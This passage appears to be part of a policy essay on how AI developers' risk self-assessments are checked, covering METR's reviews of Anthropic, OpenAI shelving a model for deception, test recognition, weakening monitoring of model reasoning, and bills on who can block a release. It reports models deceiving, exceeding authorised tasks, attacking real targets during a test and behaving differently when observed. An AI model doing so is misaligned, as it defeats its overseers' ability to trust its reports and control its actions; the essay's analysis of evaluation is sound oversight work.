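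On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised task and another of whether it reported its own actions accurately.

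OpenAI gave up a planned launch in a competitive market because of tests that no outsider had seen, which is good evidence against the claim that a developer will always find a reason to release. But the case provides little evidence about tests that failed to find a problem, since a model with an undetected flaw goes on sale and looks like a success. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also show only that the new model is worse, and both could be unsafe.

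The circumstances also favoured caution. OpenAI was under scrutiny after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and it signed the White House Accord the day after it confirmed the cancellation. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the delay was fairly short. Withholding a model for a year would be a harder test.

Two developers can also assess similar dangers and disagree. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes how OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. By late September, both companies had reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. Outsiders had too little information to tell whether Anthropic had responded to new evidence or had been too generous in its August judgement.

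### Why METR both agreed and disagreed with Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains the self-assessment that outsiders have examined most closely. In its section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm unnoticed. It also argues that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit many of the harms a misaligned model attempted.

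In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low in July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on the safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

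The two conclusions are consistent because a catastrophe requires a model that is both misaligned and capable of causing one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned and, if misaligned, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.1%. If the next model is much more capable, with the same chance of being misaligned but a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is, the risk rises to 5%. METR's agreement was therefore a judgement about the July models and gives little reassurance about more capable ones.

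METR was also not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. They checked the report's argument but did not repeat the tests behind it. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

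METR had reached a similar split verdict in May (METR, 2026) on Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the model's use. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

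The disagreement in the November review was more practical. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low, so a developer that places its models just below it can be right about the current danger and still start preparing too late.

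### Why a passed test can mislead

A test is informative only if the model behaves in it roughly as it would elsewhere. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. The engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

In nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute later replayed the scenario, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were in a test. The newer models may be safer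 or only better at recognising tests, and the replay alone can't separate the two explanations.

An assessment based on the model's own answers would also have missed the problem. When the institute asked Mythos 5 separately about such an attack, the model often answered that it would be harmful, yet telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. The incident also shows that outside testing has dangers, because the institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time.

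Suppose one model in five has a serious hidden flaw, and a test detects 80% of such flaws and never fails a sound model. If a model passes, the chance that it is flawed falls from 20% to about 5%. If the test detects only 30% of the flaws because models often recognise it, the chance after a pass is about 15%. The developer can report the same pass in both cases. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

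Testers have partly compensated by reading a model's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, but this is becoming less useful. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. The institute says other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

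Anthropic disclosed in its August report that grading during training had put considerable pressure on its models' reasoning, as Mowshowitz notes. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that graders like, which would make it harder for later readers to assess.

If a model passes a developer's test because it behaves differently under observation, an independent assessor who uses the same test on the same model will also get a misleading pass. Outside checks can correct for a developer's interest in a favourable result, but correcting for the model's behaviour requires better tests.

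### Who assesses, who publishes and who can stop a release

Experts have tended to want both risk assessments before deployment and outside audits. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70–86% agreed that pre-deployment risk assessments would be effective, and 62–87% agreed that outside audits would be. Only six respondents (7.9%) worked in industry. The survey also assumed that companies would carry out each measure well under a competent regulator, which critics of self-assessment doubt.

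The White House Accord requires its signatories to hire outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI have gone furthest in describing how theirs will work. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and space in its offices (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with four organisations, which publish independently but must accept redactions of confidential information and may be asked to delay publication.

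Members of Congress want to give the government a larger role. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who assesses, besides the developer | Who may publish | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
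| Anthropic's arrangement | METR, with employee-like access; other evaluators with less access | METR, subject to redactions; the others have narrower rights | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's arrangement | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | OpenAI |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations set up under a federal regulator | The regulator, within the law on trade secrets | The government, if a model is dangerous |
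| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Evaluations set up under a federal regulator | The regulator, within the law on trade secrets | The government, which must approve an advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The regulator, within the law on trade secrets | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow |

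Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a fair reason for limiting publication, since some of the relevant information could help criminals or competitors. But METR's November assessment shows how much evidence such limits can keep from readers. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

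METR could disclose the existence of the redactions and describe in general terms what they covered, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement on the central estimate. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A reviewer's right to publish is less useful if the company can cancel a check before the reviewer finishes it.

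In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, because otherwise nobody can distinguish a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. She also thinks developers' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so the immediate task is to produce evidence.

Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw the access it has granted. METR disclosed the ties, and in the November assessment it also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

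The charge of dependence is only partly convincing. METR has repeatedly published criticism unwelcome to Anthropic, though it has noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. The argument that METR lacks authority is stronger. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are backed by a regulator with legal powers. If METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, it could publish a warning, but Anthropic could still release the model.

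An evaluator that works with several companies is harder for any one of them to dismiss. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the AI agents they use internally. If one of the four refused to take part in a later round, outsiders would notice and ask why.

The congressional proposals would supply the missing authority in different ways. The FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model but sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer might not know in advance what would lead to a block. The MONITOR Act would require a developer to convince officials to approve a model before releasing it, whereas the EU's rules allow release while officials are still reading the developer's report. However, an understaffed regulator could delay harmless models for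 months.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to bank supervision. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, giving them a financial reason to want an accurate assessment. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Government evaluators might not publish more than METR, because federal law generally forbids officials to disclose companies' trade secrets, but they could act on evidence the public never saw.

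The threshold a bill sets for intervention matters as much as whether it grants the power to intervene. Anthropic has called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, but the critic Nathan Calvin complained that its leaked draft bill seemed to make blocking one extremely difficult. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was likely before they could use the power, it would seldom help, because the tests rarely provide such proof.

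### What this means for penalty discounts

A reward for having assessed is worth little unless someone can judge the assessment. In the earlier example, a 20% discount was worth R$200,000 to Norvale, a proper assessment of its ranking tool cost R$150,000, and a completed template cost R$2,000. Let a be the chance that the authority accepts a proper assessment and b the chance that it accepts the template. Leaving aside any effect on the chance of a fine, the proper assessment is the better investment only if

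(a − b) × R$200,000 > R$148,000

The difference between a and b must therefore exceed 74 percentage points. If an authority accepted 90% of proper assessments, it would have to reject more than 84% of the templates.

The authority needs much less skill when a proper assessment is cheap. If classifying the tool carefully cost only R$5,000 more than filling in the template, a difference of more than 2.5 percentage points would be enough. Officials can also check a classification fairly easily. Brazil's Article 12, which rewards the preliminary assessment, is therefore better suited to a discount than it might seem.

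The same approach would work badly for the most capable models. For the company with a turnover of €50 billion, a 20% discount was worth €6 million. If a thorough risk assessment cost €5 million more than a superficial one, the authority would have to accept thorough assessments at least 83 percentage points more often than superficial ones. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR estimated a twofold acceleration but would not have been surprised if the true figure had been 1.3 or 3. An official working from a redacted file to a deadline could hardly judge such work more precisely.

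A regulator could grant the larger discounts only when an outside assessor has confirmed the developer's result. The regulator should choose the assessor and charge the developer for the work, so that the assessor has no reason to be lenient. Outside assessment would make the discount more expensive to earn, so fewer companies would try.

### Repeating a sample of assessments

An experiment could settle the factual part of the dispute over self-assessment. A regulator could choose a random sample of developers' assessments and have outside teams repeat them with the same access and time. The teams should finish before they see the developer's result, so that it doesn't influence them. The experiment would also need expertise and repeatable tests, which Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

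The sample could be fairly small. Suppose five developers each assess four models a year for four dangers, and eight of the 80 results understate the danger. An outside team that repeated 24 of the 80 assessments, chosen at random, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those eight. Whether it recognised the error would depend on its skill.

The direction of the disagreements would be more revealing than their number. If developers made only honest mistakes, they should overstate a danger about as often as they understate it. Suppose the two teams disagreed on twelve results and the developer had given the more favourable answer in eleven. Chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable only about three times in a thousand, so the critics would have strong evidence of bias. If the outside teams instead kept missing dangers that the developers had found, the reply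 that only developers have the necessary skill would be much more convincing.

The developer's team and an outside team could still miss the same flaw. To measure this, a third party could train a model with a known fault and give it to both teams without revealing the fault. Repeating this with different faults would produce a detection rate for each team, which regulators could use to decide how much a passed test should count. If both teams missed most of the faults, changing who does the assessment would not make it reliable.
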